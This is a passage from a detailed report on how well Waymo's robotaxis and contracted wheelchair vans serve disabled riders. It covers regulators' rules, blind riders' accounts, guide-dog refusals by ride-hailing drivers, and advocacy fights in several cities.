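The van's driver can help the passenger get in and out, fasten the wheelchair to the floor and belt the passenger in. An Ojai offers none of this physical help. In San Francisco and Los Angeles, the passenger can also call the driver through the app before or during pickup, for example to explain which entrance has a ramp.

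Drivers can't help for long outside the van, a limit Waymo states on its accessibility page. For example, a driver will not go into a hospital to sign a passenger in for an appointment. It is less clear whether a driver will come to the front door, push a manual wheelchair up a slope or carry shopping. A passenger who needs this help should ask before the trip.

Waymo does not list the vans' operating hours or fares on these pages. Uber charged the same for a wheelchair van as for an ordinary UberX ride at the time of the 2022 trial. If Waymo charged more for its vans than for a driverless trip, it could face a claim under the ADA's ban on extra fees for disabled passengers.

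### How well does the van service work?

Waymo has published no figures on waiting times, completed trips or unmet requests for its human-driven vans. The public versions of its reports to the CPUC don't include them either.

The CPUC does collect this kind of information from companies in its pilot programmes, which cover earlier-stage robotaxi services. According to the CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*, these companies must report how many wheelchair-accessible rides people requested and how many they received. They must also count requests that failed because no vehicle was available separately from those the operator refused.

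Waymo's paid driverless service falls under a separate deployment programme. Companies in this programme report more detail about individual trips, but they can ask the CPUC to keep parts of their reports confidential. The public copies may omit individual trip details or whole tables, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Reported vehicle IDs*. A study of Waymo's empty mileage, *Only 54% of miles traveled by Waymos in California have a passenger onboard*, describes the public reports as "highly redacted".

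Even a complete report on Waymo's robotaxis might not include the wheelchair vans, since they have human drivers and belong to another company.

Much more is known about ordinary Waymo trips. Californians requested 3.9 million of them in the last three months of 2025, and Waymo fulfilled 95.5%, leaving about 175,000 unfulfilled, according to Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*. Nobody outside Waymo and its partners can tell whether wheelchair users' requests are fulfilled more or less often.

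If Waymo does publish figures, how it counts failed requests will matter. Suppose 100 people request a van, 40 give up or have their trip cancelled, and the other 60 get a van within 15 minutes. Waymo could accurately report that every completed trip began within 15 minutes, even though 40 people didn't get a ride.

In 2022, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) judged Uber's and Lyft's response times by completed wheelchair trips. Disability advocates objected that the law referred to requested trips and that cancellations were one of riders' main complaints, according to Streetsblog California's *The Controversy Over How to Regulate Wheelchair Service by Uber and Lyft* (2022).

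### What do California's rules require?

Local rules have probably produced more wheelchair vans than ADA lawsuits have. According to the Congressional Research Service, Uber and Lyft have mostly offered them where governments required, rewarded or subsidised the service. Uber was considering launching wheelchair service in New Orleans while the city debated making it compulsory. Uber lobbied against the proposal, and when the city rejected it, the company immediately took New Orleans off its list of priorities.

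Under Access for All, California's main programme, ride-hailing companies pay fees into a fund that gives grants to organisations providing on-demand transport for disabled people, including wheelchair users. A company that qualifies can reduce its fees by the amount it spends on improving its own wheelchair service. Uber asked for such a reduction in August in its *Advice Letter No. 42A Supplement* (2026).

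A company can qualify for an exemption if enough of its wheelchair trips meet the response-time standard for a full year. Under the 2022 rules, that meant at least 80% of completed wheelchair trips in an area for four consecutive quarters. According to the CPUC, the company can use its own vans or hire a contractor, as Waymo does.

The programme also makes wheelchair service easier to judge, because the CPUC's *2024 TNC Access for All Annual Benchmark Report* includes the outcomes of wheelchair trips for each ride-hailing company. The programme was due to expire in January 2026, but a bill extended it to 2032, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

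Waymo appears to fall outside Access for All, which applies to "transportation network companies", the legal category for services like Uber and Lyft. When the California Public Utilities Commission approved the Ojai, it noted that robotaxi services are not in this category. They operate as charter carriers, under separate rules. Waymo therefore seems to owe no Access for All fees and to face no response-time standard for its wheelchair vans.

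A ten-cent fee on Waymo rides would pay for very few vans. An expert for the plaintiffs in *Crawford* suggested charging that amount on every ride. At the late-2025 rate of almost 15 million trips a year in California, it would raise about $1.5 million a year from Waymo. Uber's van operator quoted $52.21 an hour, though California prices would probably be higher. At that rate, the fee would pay for about three vans running around the clock to cover both San Francisco and Los Angeles. A 50-cent fee would pay for about 16.

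The rules that do apply to Waymo are much less specific. Cruise's *Reply to Protest and Comments to Application for Driverless Deployment Permit* (2021) points out that one of California's four goals for robotaxi services is to extend their benefits to everyone, including people with disabilities. A company's safety plan must also cover disabled passengers. Neither sets a required number of accessible vehicles or a maximum wait.

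The approval process gives wheelchair users little opportunity to ask for more. They can protest a company's request if it is discriminatory, for example, but they can't use a protest to reopen policies the CPUC has already settled. CPUC staff direct broader policy arguments to a separate rulemaking, which began in August 2025.

Accessibility is not prominent in that rulemaking either. The CPUC (2025) invited views on accessibility when it opened the rulemaking, but highlighted other topics, such as airports, shared rides, privately owned self-driving cars and unaccompanied minors. Two years earlier, the CPUC (2023) had recommended ensuring that requirements for wheelchair service "evolve with new technologies".

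The first proposed decision, the CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* of 4 September 2026, has no section on wheelchair access. Its five topics are exemptions from vehicle rules, suspended permits, public information about where robotaxis may operate, airports and new vehicle types. Commissioners could vote on it on 8 October at the earliest.

Under this proposal, a company adding a new model to a paid driverless service would have to submit an updated safety plan, as Waymo did for the Ojai, but the model would not need a ramp.

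The proposal also postpones larger policy changes for what the CPUC calls purpose-built vehicles, which lack a steering wheel and other equipment for human drivers. The CPUC's reason is that these vehicles are still at an early stage. For wheelchair users, that early stage is a reason to act sooner, because a ramp and a wheelchair space are much easier to include before a company has finished designing a vehicle. The next decision will deal with unaccompanied minors, so any rule on wheelchair access will probably have to come later.

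## What do disabled riders and independent studies report about driverless rides?

Most published accounts of driverless rides by disabled people come from blind riders, and the only vehicle they name is Waymo's Jaguar. These riders like having no driver, especially because a driver might refuse their guide dog. They complain about where the car stops, the price and screens they can't use. Accounts by people with other disabilities are rare, and there seems to be no published account of an Ojai trip by a disabled rider.

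Waymo opened the Ojai to all riders in three cities only in August, Washenko reported. The closest thing to a disabled rider's first-hand account of it comes from Jordan, a blind man who works at Saavi Services for the Blind in Phoenix. In the National Federation of the Blind's *From the Backseat to the Driver's Seat*, apparently written around May 2026, he says Waymo recently invited him to ride in the Ojai, but the trip he describes is in a Jaguar.

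Jordan says the Ojai has "basic Braille labeling of door buttons". This is the clearest clue so far to where the braille is, because Waymo has not said. He doesn't say whether he felt the labels himself or heard about them from Waymo.

| Rider | Place and date | Vehicle | Connection with Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruben Brunt, who has a rare eye disorder | San Francisco, April 2026 | Jaguar | None reported |
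| Jordan, who is blind | Phoenix, about May 2026 | Jaguar | Waymo sponsors his organisation's events |
| Sarah Funes, who is partially blind and partially paralysed | Not stated, by May 2026 | Not stated | None reported |
| Claire Stanley, who is legally blind | West Coast, 2025 | Not stated | Waymo works with her employer |
| A disabled writer who doesn't drive | Tempe, Arizona, undated | Not stated | None reported |
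| Teresa and Sheldon, blinded veterans | Phoenix, undated | Not stated | Waymo published their accounts |
| Sharon Giovinazzo, who is blind | Undated | Not stated | Waymo published her account |

### Why do many blind riders prefer a car without a driver?

The Star's *Blind Waymo users revel in the joy of riding alone* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, describes a rider named Brunt who can't drive and had never been alone in a car before Waymo. He sometimes travels for an hour across San Francisco Bay just to ride in a Waymo. He describes choosing his own music and feeling as if he were in his own car.

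Teresa, who drove before she lost her sight, told Waymo that as a passenger she sometimes felt like "a kid in the back seat with no say". On her first Waymo ride, she teared up when she realised she was alone in a car again.

Other riders value not having to interact with a driver. Funes says she gets in and is alone. Sheldon told Waymo that he no longer has to deal with a driver who doesn't want to talk to him.

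The most persuasive account of this kind is Streetsblog USA's *I Tried to Hate-Ride a Waymo. Turns Out, I Loved It*, whose writer expected to dislike the ride. She works on transport for disabled people who don't drive. In the Waymo, she didn't have to explain herself to anyone, whereas when relatives or colleagues give her a lift, she feels she has to seem grateful and justify the errand. With taxi drivers, she has to be friendly without inviting flirtation. She once reported a Lyft driver who harassed her and took her off the route, then lay awake for several nights worrying that he would find her.

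Stanley also worries about male drivers, because she can't see what they are doing. A driverless car removes this risk, but not the risk from people outside. The Star reports that attacks on Waymo cars have trapped riders inside.

The Streetsblog USA writer enjoyed the ride a lot. She would choose a Waymo over a taxi or a lift from her family and, if it were cheap enough, over a bus or train. But she worries that if many people did the same, towns would spread out and public transport would get worse, leaving disabled people who can't afford a car ride with fewer ways to leave home.

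### How often do human drivers refuse guide dogs?

Drivers for Uber and Lyft refuse guide dogs often enough that the US government has sued both companies. Nobody seems to have published a reliable refusal rate.

The Justice Department's *Complaint* (2025), filed against Uber on 11 September, alleges that Uber receives thousands of complaints of disability discrimination a year. It describes the experiences of 17 people, including Michael May, a blind man from Reno. According to the complaint, May was waiting outside a San Francisco hotel in September 2024 when his Uber arrived. He crossed in front of it with his guide dog, and the driver drove past the entrance and cancelled the ride seconds later.

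Ryan Dour, a blind man in San Francisco, allows an extra 30 minutes when he has to use Uber, in case drivers refuse his dog. He often pays more for another private service instead. Riders like him may find a driverless car worth paying a higher fare for.

Jason Ludwig, a veteran with a service dog, missed a flight after Uber drivers refused him several times. He drove sixteen hours home, and the drive left him in bed for five days with back pain. Uber offered him a $15 credit, according to the National Federation of the Blind's *United States Department of Justice Sues Uber for $125 Million*. Drivers also refused a seven-year-old boy, saying his folding wheelchair would not fit, even when the car was obviously large enough.

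The government still has to prove these allegations. Uber disputes them and says that riders with guide dogs deserve a respectful experience (Claims Journal, 2025). Uber lets riders tell drivers in advance that they are bringing a service animal, but the Justice Department says discrimination continued after Uber introduced this option.

In March 2026 the court denied Uber's request to dismiss the government's case against it, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Uber Technologies, Inc*. The ruling lets the case proceed but does not decide whether Uber broke the law. On 11 August the two sides negotiated for nearly eight hours without reaching a settlement, according to the docket in Pollard's *United States v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (2025). The court has scheduled a jury trial for 15 February 2028. The government is seeking $125 million for riders who complained.

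On 9 November 2026, the Justice Department (2026) filed a similar suit against Lyft, seeking $53 million. James Rath, who is legally blind, says Lyft drivers have repeatedly refused him since he got a guide dog in November 2025. In June, one drove away from an airport without him. He says Lyft followed up on his complaint only after he posted about it on social media, and then gave him a $10 credit (ABC News, *DOJ sues Lyft for allegedly discriminating against people with disabilities*, 2026). Lyft disputes the government's allegations and says it can permanently ban drivers who refuse service animals.

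Complaint totals are a poor guide to how often drivers refuse rides. They leave out riders who have given up complaining, and they can rise when organisations encourage people to report. The American Council of the Blind, for example, passed on a government lawyer's request that its members keep sending in their stories. In a letter to the Washington Post, *I am blind. Self-driving cars like Waymo give people like me independence* (2025), Stanley calls refusals a weekly, if not daily, indignity. She hears about many cases as the council's director of advocacy, but her description is not a measured rate.

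The problem has continued despite earlier attempts to fix it. Blind passengers won a nationwide settlement with Uber over their right to travel with service animals, according to the Congressional Research Service.

A robotaxi has no driver to refuse a rider's dog, insult the rider or ask intrusive questions. Uber drivers have also refused to let Elizabeth Lawrence, whose prosthetic limb doesn't bend, sit in front for the legroom, but Waymo lets riders take any seat except the driver's.

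Some Waymo customers may still get a human driver. In Austin, riders can book a Waymo through the Uber app, but only if they turn on autonomous rides. Uber could presumably still send an ordinary car if no Waymo is nearby. Jordan also warns that some of Waymo's accessibility options may be limited in the Uber app.

### How many blind riders find the trip fully accessible?

In a survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, 49% of blind and low-vision riders called their experience in a self-driving car fully accessible, compared with 75% of sighted riders. *Navigating Toward AI* (Heydarian, Whistler and Silverman, 2026) reports the survey, which 1,735 US adults took between July and October 2025. Of these, 165 had ridden in a self-driving car, including 35 who were blind or had low vision.

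The 49% comes from only 35 people, so even if they had been a random sample, the true figure could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. The survey also covered cars other than Waymo's. Of all 165 riders, 56% had ridden in a Waymo and 41% in a self-driving Tesla, and many of those Teslas probably had someone at the wheel.

In the full survey, 47% of blind and low-vision people considered it extremely important for companies to develop self-driving cars, compared with 12% of sighted people. But most people in the survey valued public transport more than self-driving cars, and blind and low-vision people supported public transport almost unanimously. Of all disabled respondents, 92% rated good public transport extremely important.

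### What do riders find difficult?

**Finding the car.** Brunt couldn't tell exactly where his Waymo was, so he used the app to play the car's melody and followed the sound. Jordan finds the horn slightly more reliable than the melody. Sheldon says he learned from the app that his car was 100 yards to his left, so he didn't have to ask anyone.

One blind respondent to the foundation's survey wanted a sound to help locate the car, which Waymo already offers. The respondent may have ridden with another company or may not have known about the feature. If they didn't know about it, a better introduction to the app would help more than a new feature.

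Waymo has a setting to shorten the walk to and from the car, but Jordan has still sometimes had to walk nearly a quarter of a mile in busy areas. On the commute he describes, the car stopped across the street from his house. Cars have also dropped him in alleys, beside dumpsters and across a busy street from his destination. Another rider said in the survey that cars had repeatedly stopped nowhere near the destination and that giving feedback changed nothing.

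Anil, who directs the National Federation of the Blind's blindness initiatives, had a better experience. He told Waymo that the car picked him up within a foot of the kerb. His account, published on Waymo's own site, seems to describe a single ride. Jordan's account is better evidence of how often things go wrong because he rides regularly.

Jordan always found his way from the alleys, but he teaches blind people to travel with a cane. He warns that a rider needs these skills on every trip. Someone who has recently lost their sight, or who can't walk far, could be in trouble there.

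He is also frustrated that blind riders can't adjust the pickup or dropoff point on the map by themselves. Waymo's advice to enter the name of a business instead of a shopping centre solves part of this problem, but it doesn't help at a park entrance or a friend's back gate, which may have no name to enter.

**Using the screens.** Jordan says he can't use the Jaguar's touchscreen without help from a sighted person, and a blind survey participant reported a similar problem. He asks for better voice control and a conversational assistant. Waymo has since added Gemini to the Ojai, but a rider has to press an on-screen icon to start it.

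Jordan needed a workaround with Google Assistant even to play music, which he calls maddening. Brunt's music started automatically when his Spotify account connected to the car. The two men may have used different apps or settings, so a new rider probably can't learn much from this difference about what to expect.

When the Streetsblog USA writer can't find an ordinary ride-hailing car, she often phones the driver. She can't easily read number plates and has got into strangers' cars by mistake. She found her Waymo without much trouble because no other vehicles were nearby, but she wondered how riders would get help in a more crowded place. Rider Support can direct her remotely, but there is no driver to get out and wave to her.

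Funes says she would use only Waymo if it didn't cost almost three times as much as other services. The Star puts the average difference at around 30%. Both could be true, since fares vary with the time and the trip. If another service charged $20 a ride, ten commuting trips a week would cost $60 more with Waymo at a 30% difference, and $400 more at triple the fare.

Of the disabled people in the survey who had ridden in a self-driving car, 36% could afford a ride whenever they wanted or needed one, and 22% couldn't afford to ride again. Disabled people in general are probably less able to afford rides than these figures suggest, because the survey respondents were unusually well educated and most had worked recently.

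The Star attributes part of the higher price to Waymo's small fleet, which had about 1,000 cars in the Bay Area in May, compared with tens of thousands of Uber and Lyft drivers. The Ojai could reduce fares if its lower cost lets Waymo run more cars, but Waymo may not pass the savings on to riders.

### How close are the blindness organisations to Waymo?

Several organisations that support Waymo also receive money or attention from it. The company gets feedback from disability organisations through its Accessibility Network. According to The Star, it has given money to some of its partners and used blind riders' stories in publicity meant to counter negative views of its cars.

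The American Council of the Blind, which works with Waymo, supports the company's plans in Washington, D.C. In her letter, Stanley urged officials there to let Waymo carry passengers without a human driver in the car.

The National Federation of the Blind has worked with Waymo for years. Waymo has sponsored the federation's Arizona conventions, its Washington Seminar two years in a row, and a congressional reception. Jordan discloses these ties and says they give blind people real influence. He still lists the car's faults in detail, which makes his praise easier to believe.

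In 2023, the LightHouse for the Blind and Visually Impaired in San Francisco joined more than a dozen other groups in urging California to let Waymo charge for rides, according to Axios' *Disability advocates push for robotaxi expansion*. Giovinazzo, its chief executive, also said at the time that driverless services needed more wheelchair-accessible vehicles. On Waymo's site, she says the company has included the LightHouse in its discussions and given it a say, and she praises Waymo for accepting her guide dog.

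Waymo chooses which stories to publish, so its site can show that some blind people love riding in its cars but not how many do. The newspaper interviews and the Streetsblog USA article are more independent, though reporters also look for striking stories. These limits don't cast doubt on the guide-dog argument, because the evidence that drivers refuse dogs comes mainly from riders' complaints about Uber and Lyft.

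Heuser (2024), in *Don't Keep Us Out of the Revolution!*, studied how representatives of disability organisations viewed robotaxis in California. Beginning in January 2024, she interviewed seven representatives and one person who had worked on accessibility at a self-driving company. Five of the organisations had held events sponsored by such a company, and three interviewees served on a company's accessibility committee. Heuser kept the answers confidential so that interviewees could speak honestly without risking their organisations' funding.

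Interviewees who opposed accessibility rules tended to trust the companies, and many had worked well with one. Those who worried about safety, access and cost were more likely to want rules. This doesn't prove that sponsorship changed anyone's mind, because people who already liked the technology may have been more willing to work with the companies.

One interviewee who uses a wheelchair opposed minimum requirements, partly because Cruise was already making progress on accessible design. But Cruise's wheelchair-accessible vehicle never reached the public.

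Heuser's eight interviews can show the range of opinions but not how common each one is. Only three of the eight interviewees had ridden in a robotaxi, and most spoke about Waymo or Cruise as they were in early 2024.

Her interviewee from a national blindness organisation supported robotaxis but doubted that they worked yet for someone with no sight. Riders' published accounts can't settle this because they rarely describe how much the rider can see. Jordan, for example, evidently had some sight as a child, because he sat inches from the television to play video games.

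### What do blind passengers want from the car?

*Designing for Dignity while Driving* (Ma, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which researchers in Australia took blind and low-vision people on a simulated driverless ride. They recruited 16 people with an average age of 56, seven of them totally blind. Groups of up to three rode on public roads in an ordinary Kia van, driven by a sighted person who did not speak to them.

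The participants began with a lot of faith in driverless cars, but they needed information during the ride to build real trust. They also wanted to have some control and enjoy the trip, without getting constant messages or being treated as helpless.

The participants' initial faith may partly reflect the audio-described promotional video that the researchers played before the ride, in which the LightHouse's chief executive explains why she rides with Waymo. Only one participant listed taxis or Uber among their main ways of travelling, so the group had less everyday experience of ride-hailing than many riders who praise Waymo.

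After the ride, the participants handled objects that stood for different kinds of touch signal, such as a small vibrating motor, a heat pad and modelling clay. They generally preferred speech to touch signals, which often didn't help unless people could tell what they meant and what to do in response. Jordan, for example, knows to stop and wait when his phone vibrates steadily at the pickup point.

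*Dude, Where's My (Autonomous) Car?*, by Fink, Brown and colleagues, found that blind and low-vision travellers prefer to use speech and their own phones. Waymo's reliance on a smartphone therefore suits many blind people well, although it excludes anyone without one.

Bloomquist's *Improving Accessibility of Fully Automated Driving Systems for Blind and Low Vision* adds that blind riders need explanations of what the car is doing. Jordan gets some of these on his commute, when the Jaguar announces that it is waiting for an intersection to clear. Before riders choose where to get out, they also need to know how far they will have to walk and whether there is anything to trip over. Waymo's app warns about long walks, but the company doesn't describe a similar warning about tripping hazards.

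### Whose experiences are missing?

People with physical disabilities hardly appear in the research on actual rides. The foundation's survey included 159 of them, and only nine had been in a self-driving car. If they had ridden at the same rate as people with other disabilities, about 16 would have. Heydarian and colleagues suggest that many couldn't get into the cars. Because so few had ridden, the researchers left this group out of the later questions about the experience and how to improve it.

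Asking only existing riders what to change will therefore miss the people with the biggest problem. One power wheelchair user in the survey gave advice that Jaguar passengers would not have given. After trying a demonstration vehicle, they warned that its ramp would be dangerously steep unless the car stopped where the ramp could reach the kerb.

Accounts from older riders are also hard to find. In Waymo's *From the road* (October 2026), the head of a seniors' foundation in San Diego praises the service for helping older people do more. This is an organisation's endorsement, and it includes no information on whether an older person with a stiff hip could climb into the car.

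Research on real robotaxi rides is only beginning, even for passengers in general. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) is, by its own account, the first study of people's experiences with robotaxi services in real use. Its researchers interviewed 18 passengers and recorded 22 rides of their own in three Chinese cities, but they did not focus on disability. A similar study of the Ojai could start with riders who use canes, walkers or folding wheelchairs, since its low step and handle should matter most to them.

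## What have disability advocates asked for, and how have Waymo and public authorities answered?

In most places where Waymo operates or hopes to, advocates for wheelchair users have generally asked for vehicles that people can board in their wheelchairs and waits no longer than other passengers have. They have won little so far. Nevada requires Waymo only to refer wheelchair users to another provider, San Diego has no power to set conditions, and a committee in Washington, D.C., voted down a bill that included a quota for accessible robotaxis.

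### Nevada: a ride or a referral?

On 20 August 2026, Nevada's transport regulator unanimously approved Waymo's application to carry paying passengers in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. Waymo may run up to 1,000 vehicles there in its first year (Nevada Transportation Authority, 2026). The regulator also approved Tesla for 5,000 vehicles and Aviari, an Uber subsidiary, for 1,000.

Six days later, Kelsey Brickl, the advocate with the 388-pound power wheelchair, filed an emergency petition asking the regulator to reconsider and to pause Waymo's rollout until the company showed how it would serve people like her. She told Girnus that she objects only to fleets that endanger the access power wheelchair users already have, not to driverless cars in general.

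The Nevada law behind the dispute requires a robotaxi company to have a policy against disability discrimination. If the company can't provide an accessible vehicle, it must direct the passenger to an accessible alternative, "if available". Streetsblog describes the law as requiring companies to provide accessible vehicles on request, but the wording Girnus quotes allows a referral instead. That wording also seems to excuse the company if nobody nearby can carry the passenger.

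Brickl wanted to know whom Waymo would refer passengers to, and whether that service could take a complex power wheelchair. She had trouble arranging her own accessible ride from the Las Vegas airport to a hotel on the Strip. One company quoted $373 each way and hung up when she questioned the price. Another would have charged $254 but took wheelchairs only up to 300 pounds. She and her husband finally booked a suite at a different hotel so they could add a $1,000 arrival package that includes transport.

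The regulator replied that a person who is not a party to a case can't challenge the decision through the agency and would have to go to court. Brickl said that state law lets people with a direct and substantial interest intervene, and that her disabilities make an emergency lawsuit in Nevada unrealistic. According to Streetsblog, the law clearly allows petitions for a reversal within 15 days, and the agency did not explain why it considered itself exempt.

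This argument over procedure left Brickl's question unanswered. The regulator said only that companies must deal with accessibility before they receive a final permit. Waymo said it would comply with Nevada's requirements and was assessing how to go beyond them. Waymo had no contract for accessible rides in the state at that point.

Waymo opened to the public in Las Vegas on 14 September, 25 days after the approval. Its fleet there was its first made up mainly of Ojais, according to *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas* (Herger, 2026). In October it added the airport (McCarthy, *Waymo Expands Driverless Robotaxi Service to Las Vegas Airport*), so other passengers can now hail a robotaxi where Brickl couldn't find a ride.

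The regulator was to issue permits only after its staff had checked the conditions, so the staff presumably accepted Waymo's arrangements. Waymo's help page refers wheelchair users in Las Vegas to three taxi companies, which seems to satisfy the rule. A passenger with a very heavy chair would still have to ask each company whether its vans can carry the chair. There seems to be no published decision on Brickl's petition.

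### Washington, D.C.: should robotaxis follow the taxi rule?

The D.C. Council was considering whether to allow robotaxis, so it could have made wheelchair access a condition of approval. The bill before it in July would have let companies run fleets of up to 200 vehicles without requiring any of them to take wheelchairs.

The District requires 20% of a taxi fleet to be wheelchair-accessible. This rule does not cover Uber and Lyft, because the District let them in more than a decade ago without requiring accessible rides. Jonathan Rogers of the Department of For-Hire Vehicles told NOTUS that this was a "big flaw" and that the Council should require access this time.

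He also said that taxis complete about 96% of the District's wheelchair-accessible rides, and that they provided more than 166,000 in 2025. If both figures describe the same year, other companies together provided only about 7,000. This is good evidence that ride-hailing companies will not provide much wheelchair service unless required to, but weaker evidence that a quota is enough, since the District's taxis are short of drivers and keep limited hours.

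Disabled residents were divided over the bill. Kelly Mack, who expects most of the wheelchair-accessible Ubers and Lyfts she orders to cancel, asked the Council to require access so that disabled people would not have to sue for it. She and her husband once had to go to the airport a day before an early flight because paratransit couldn't guarantee them an accessible vehicle in time. Claire Stanley of the American Council of the Blind supported the bill. Some drivers refuse her guide dog, and paratransit can turn a 20-minute trip into an hour.

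The advocates' positions overlap. Heidi Case, a wheelchair user who wanted stricter rules, said she supported other disabled people getting what they need. She wanted the companies' duties to cover everyone.

Waymo said it had found no suitable electric vehicle. It told NOTUS that it was assessing how to provide an additional fleet of accessible vehicles alongside its robotaxis if the District allowed it to operate there.

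On 10 November Charles Allen, who chairs the Council's transport committee, unveiled a revised bill with much more for wheelchair users. Greg Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*, sets out the changes:

- Companies would have to start adding wheelchair-accessible robotaxis by 1 January 2032. The deadline would come sooner if such a vehicle entered commercial service elsewhere in the United States, in which case they would have 18 months from the date the District certified this.
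- Accessible robotaxis would have to make up 20% of each fleet by 2034. With a limit of 200 vehicles per company and 800 in the whole city, that would mean at most 160.
- The Department of For-Hire Vehicles would have to eliminate the gap in waiting times between wheelchair users and other passengers, across taxis and ride-hailing as well as robotaxis.
- Part of the fees from robotaxis would pay for better transport for disabled people.

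The 2032 deadline was a sensible response to Waymo's claim that no suitable vehicle exists. It gave companies about five years to get one made, but would not have let them keep waiting once a competitor had done so.

The fund would have been small at first. After administrative costs, disability transport would have received a quarter of the money for the first three years and half after that. If 800 robotaxis each drove 40,000 miles a year (an invented figure), the proposed 7.5 cents a mile would raise $2.4 million, a quarter of which is $600,000. At the $52.21 an hour that a contractor once quoted Uber, that would keep one wheelchair van running around the clock for a year, with some money left over.

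Allen's committee voted the bill down on 12 November, two days after he unveiled the new version (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). It's hard to tell from the vote what members thought of the wheelchair rules, because the bill would also have given ride-hailing drivers the right to organise, which no other city had tried. For now, Stanley can't hail a robotaxi in Washington, and Mack still has no reliable ride on demand.

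### San Diego: asking a city that can't decide

San Diego's Accessibility Advisory Board made the most detailed local request. In *Ensuring Equitable and Accessible Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles in San Diego* (2026), a letter of 11 March, it asked the mayor, the City Council and the transit agency to set conditions before Waymo opened:

- At least 10% of the fleet should be wheelchair-accessible and available at all hours, with waits comparable to those for other vehicles.
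- People who need help getting in, getting out or securing a mobility device should have a ride option that provides it.
- Waymo should set up an ADA hotline and a formal complaints procedure before it starts.
- The city should receive a report on disability complaints every year, starting in June 2027, and should audit the service.

The board also warned that older people who are not used to smartphones could be stranded if something went wrong and no one was there to help.

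The board asked for an accessible alternative for people who can't use a standard robotaxi, so human-driven vans could apparently meet the 10% target. Waymo could then comply without a new vehicle, which the D.C. bill would not allow. In a fleet of 200, the target would mean 20 vans. But staffing them day and night at the same $52.21 an hour would cost about $9 million a year, minus what they earned in fares.

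The main obstacle was that the state licenses robotaxis, so San Diego could not impose the board's conditions even if it agreed with all of them.

In January the directors of San Diego's transit agency voted 12 to 1 to oppose expanding driverless services without local oversight, according to the Times of San Diego (2026). They urged the state to restore communities' right to vote on whether the cars may operate. On 14 September the City Council unanimously asked the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars run, according to *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (Voice of San Diego, 2026).

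Waymo opened its San Diego service to anyone with the app on 14 October, two months after state regulators approved paid rides in the Ojai. Local transport officials were still calling for more control over driverless vehicles in mid-November, this time after California's freeway ban and an incident at a trolley station (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*).

Waymo does not seem to have publicly answered the board's letter. Its help page lists no wheelchair service for San Diego, so the board has apparently received neither the human-driven vans nor the equal wait times it asked for.

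### Portland, Minnesota and London

In Portland, the legal advocacy group Disability Rights Oregon called the city's welcome to Waymo an exciting step, but only if the City Council held the company to its promises. In its *Statement on Waymo Driverless Cars in Portland*, the group demanded that accessible rides be guaranteed and that the cars reliably recognise wheelchair users in crosswalks. In July, Waymo was still only mapping the streets, according to Portland Monthly's *Self-Driving Taxi Service Waymo Begins Mapping Portland Streets* (2026), so the city had time to set conditions, if Oregon law allows it.

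In Minnesota, Waymo backed a state bill that would have authorised driverless vehicles with few accessibility requirements. The bill failed in a House committee in spring 2026 after members couldn't agree on amendments, including one on wheelchair-accessible vehicles, according to Wheelchair Travel's *News Roundup*. A competing Democratic bill had stricter requirements.

The same debate followed in Minneapolis and St. Paul. The Minneapolis City Council passed an ordinance requiring a person in every autonomous vehicle while it operates, but the mayor vetoed it. On 15 October the council failed to override the veto, as FOX 9 reported in *Driverless rideshares* (2026). The person on board might have folded a rider's wheelchair or offered an arm, but the ordinance would not have required ramps.

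In neighbouring St Paul, the council president proposed that the planning commission study possible rules. MPR News' *St. Paul council members join Minneapolis in push* (2026) lists safety, data-sharing and worker protections as the subjects, but not accessibility.

Uber and the British firm Wayve received London's first licences in August, and Uber put 15 vehicles on the road there on 3 September, each with a safety driver, according to *'Driverless cars don't see disabled people as people'* (Giles, 2026). Waymo also plans to launch in London.

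Rensa Gaunt, of the campaign group Inclusion London, told Giles that many disabled people need a taxi driver to help them find the car, carry luggage or use the ramp. She compared the possible loss of this help to the removal of staff from trains, which has already made assistance harder to get. But she also called it an "exciting prospect" that no driver could refuse a guide dog.

In early September, Transport for London had not yet published its guidance for the new type of robotaxi permit, so campaigners could still press for access rules before companies applied.

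### Could robotaxis weaken the services wheelchair users rely on?

Brickl never rides in Waymo's cars. Her larger fear is that the company will damage transport she can use, and she calls the existing network of accessible vehicles "very fragile".

Taxi companies buy and staff wheelchair vans partly with money from ordinary fares. If a robotaxi company takes many of the ordinary passengers but no wheelchair users, a taxi company could lose the income that helps pay for its wheelchair trips, which are more expensive to provide. If it then closes, wheelchair users can't switch to a robotaxi as other passengers can.

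The main evidence is the effect of Uber and Lyft on taxis. Wheelchair Travel argues that the two companies put many taxi companies out of business and that fewer wheelchair taxis are on the road today than in 2010. It gives no count for either year, and any decline could have other causes, such as the cost of vans or the shortage of drivers. The D.C. figures show that wheelchair users there would lose 96% of accessible rides if the taxis disappeared, but they don't show that robotaxis will harm taxis.

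According to Streetsblog, several independent studies found that about half of trips with services such as Uber and Waymo replaced a more sustainable way of travelling. Many of these trips would have been on public transport, and each lost fare leaves an agency with less money for accessible service. Some would presumably have been on foot or by bicycle, so the share of trips that replaced buses and trains is smaller than half.

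Nobody seems to have measured whether wheelchair-accessible taxis became scarcer or paratransit got worse after Waymo arrived in a city. Phoenix and San Francisco would be good places to check, since Waymo has operated there for years.

Some critics think that robotaxis also distract from better solutions. Rua-Mae Williams, who studies disability and technology at Purdue University, describes a "disability diversion", in which defenders of a technology answer criticism by saying that it will save disabled people. Williams told Giles that the real problem is inaccessible public transport, but accepted that some disabled people would still need taxis for the first or last part of a journey, however good the trains were.

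### How do state laws limit cities?

Advocates often find it easiest to persuade a city, but in many states the city can't act. State legislatures passed laws in the 2010s that took control of ride-hailing away from local governments, and some have done the same for driverless cars. Wheelchair Travel describes these examples:

| State | Law | What local governments may not do | Wheelchair access required |
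|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | Ride-hailing law of 2017 | Tax ride-hailing companies or set operating standards for them | No |
| Ohio | Ride-hailing law of 2015 | Apply their taxi rules to ride-hailing | No |
| Georgia | Ride-hailing law of 2015 and a separate law on driverless vehicles | Regulate ride-hailing or taxis, or limit the operation of driverless vehicles | No |
| Missouri | House Bill 2069, on robotaxis | Ban robotaxis, tax them or set requirements for them | No |

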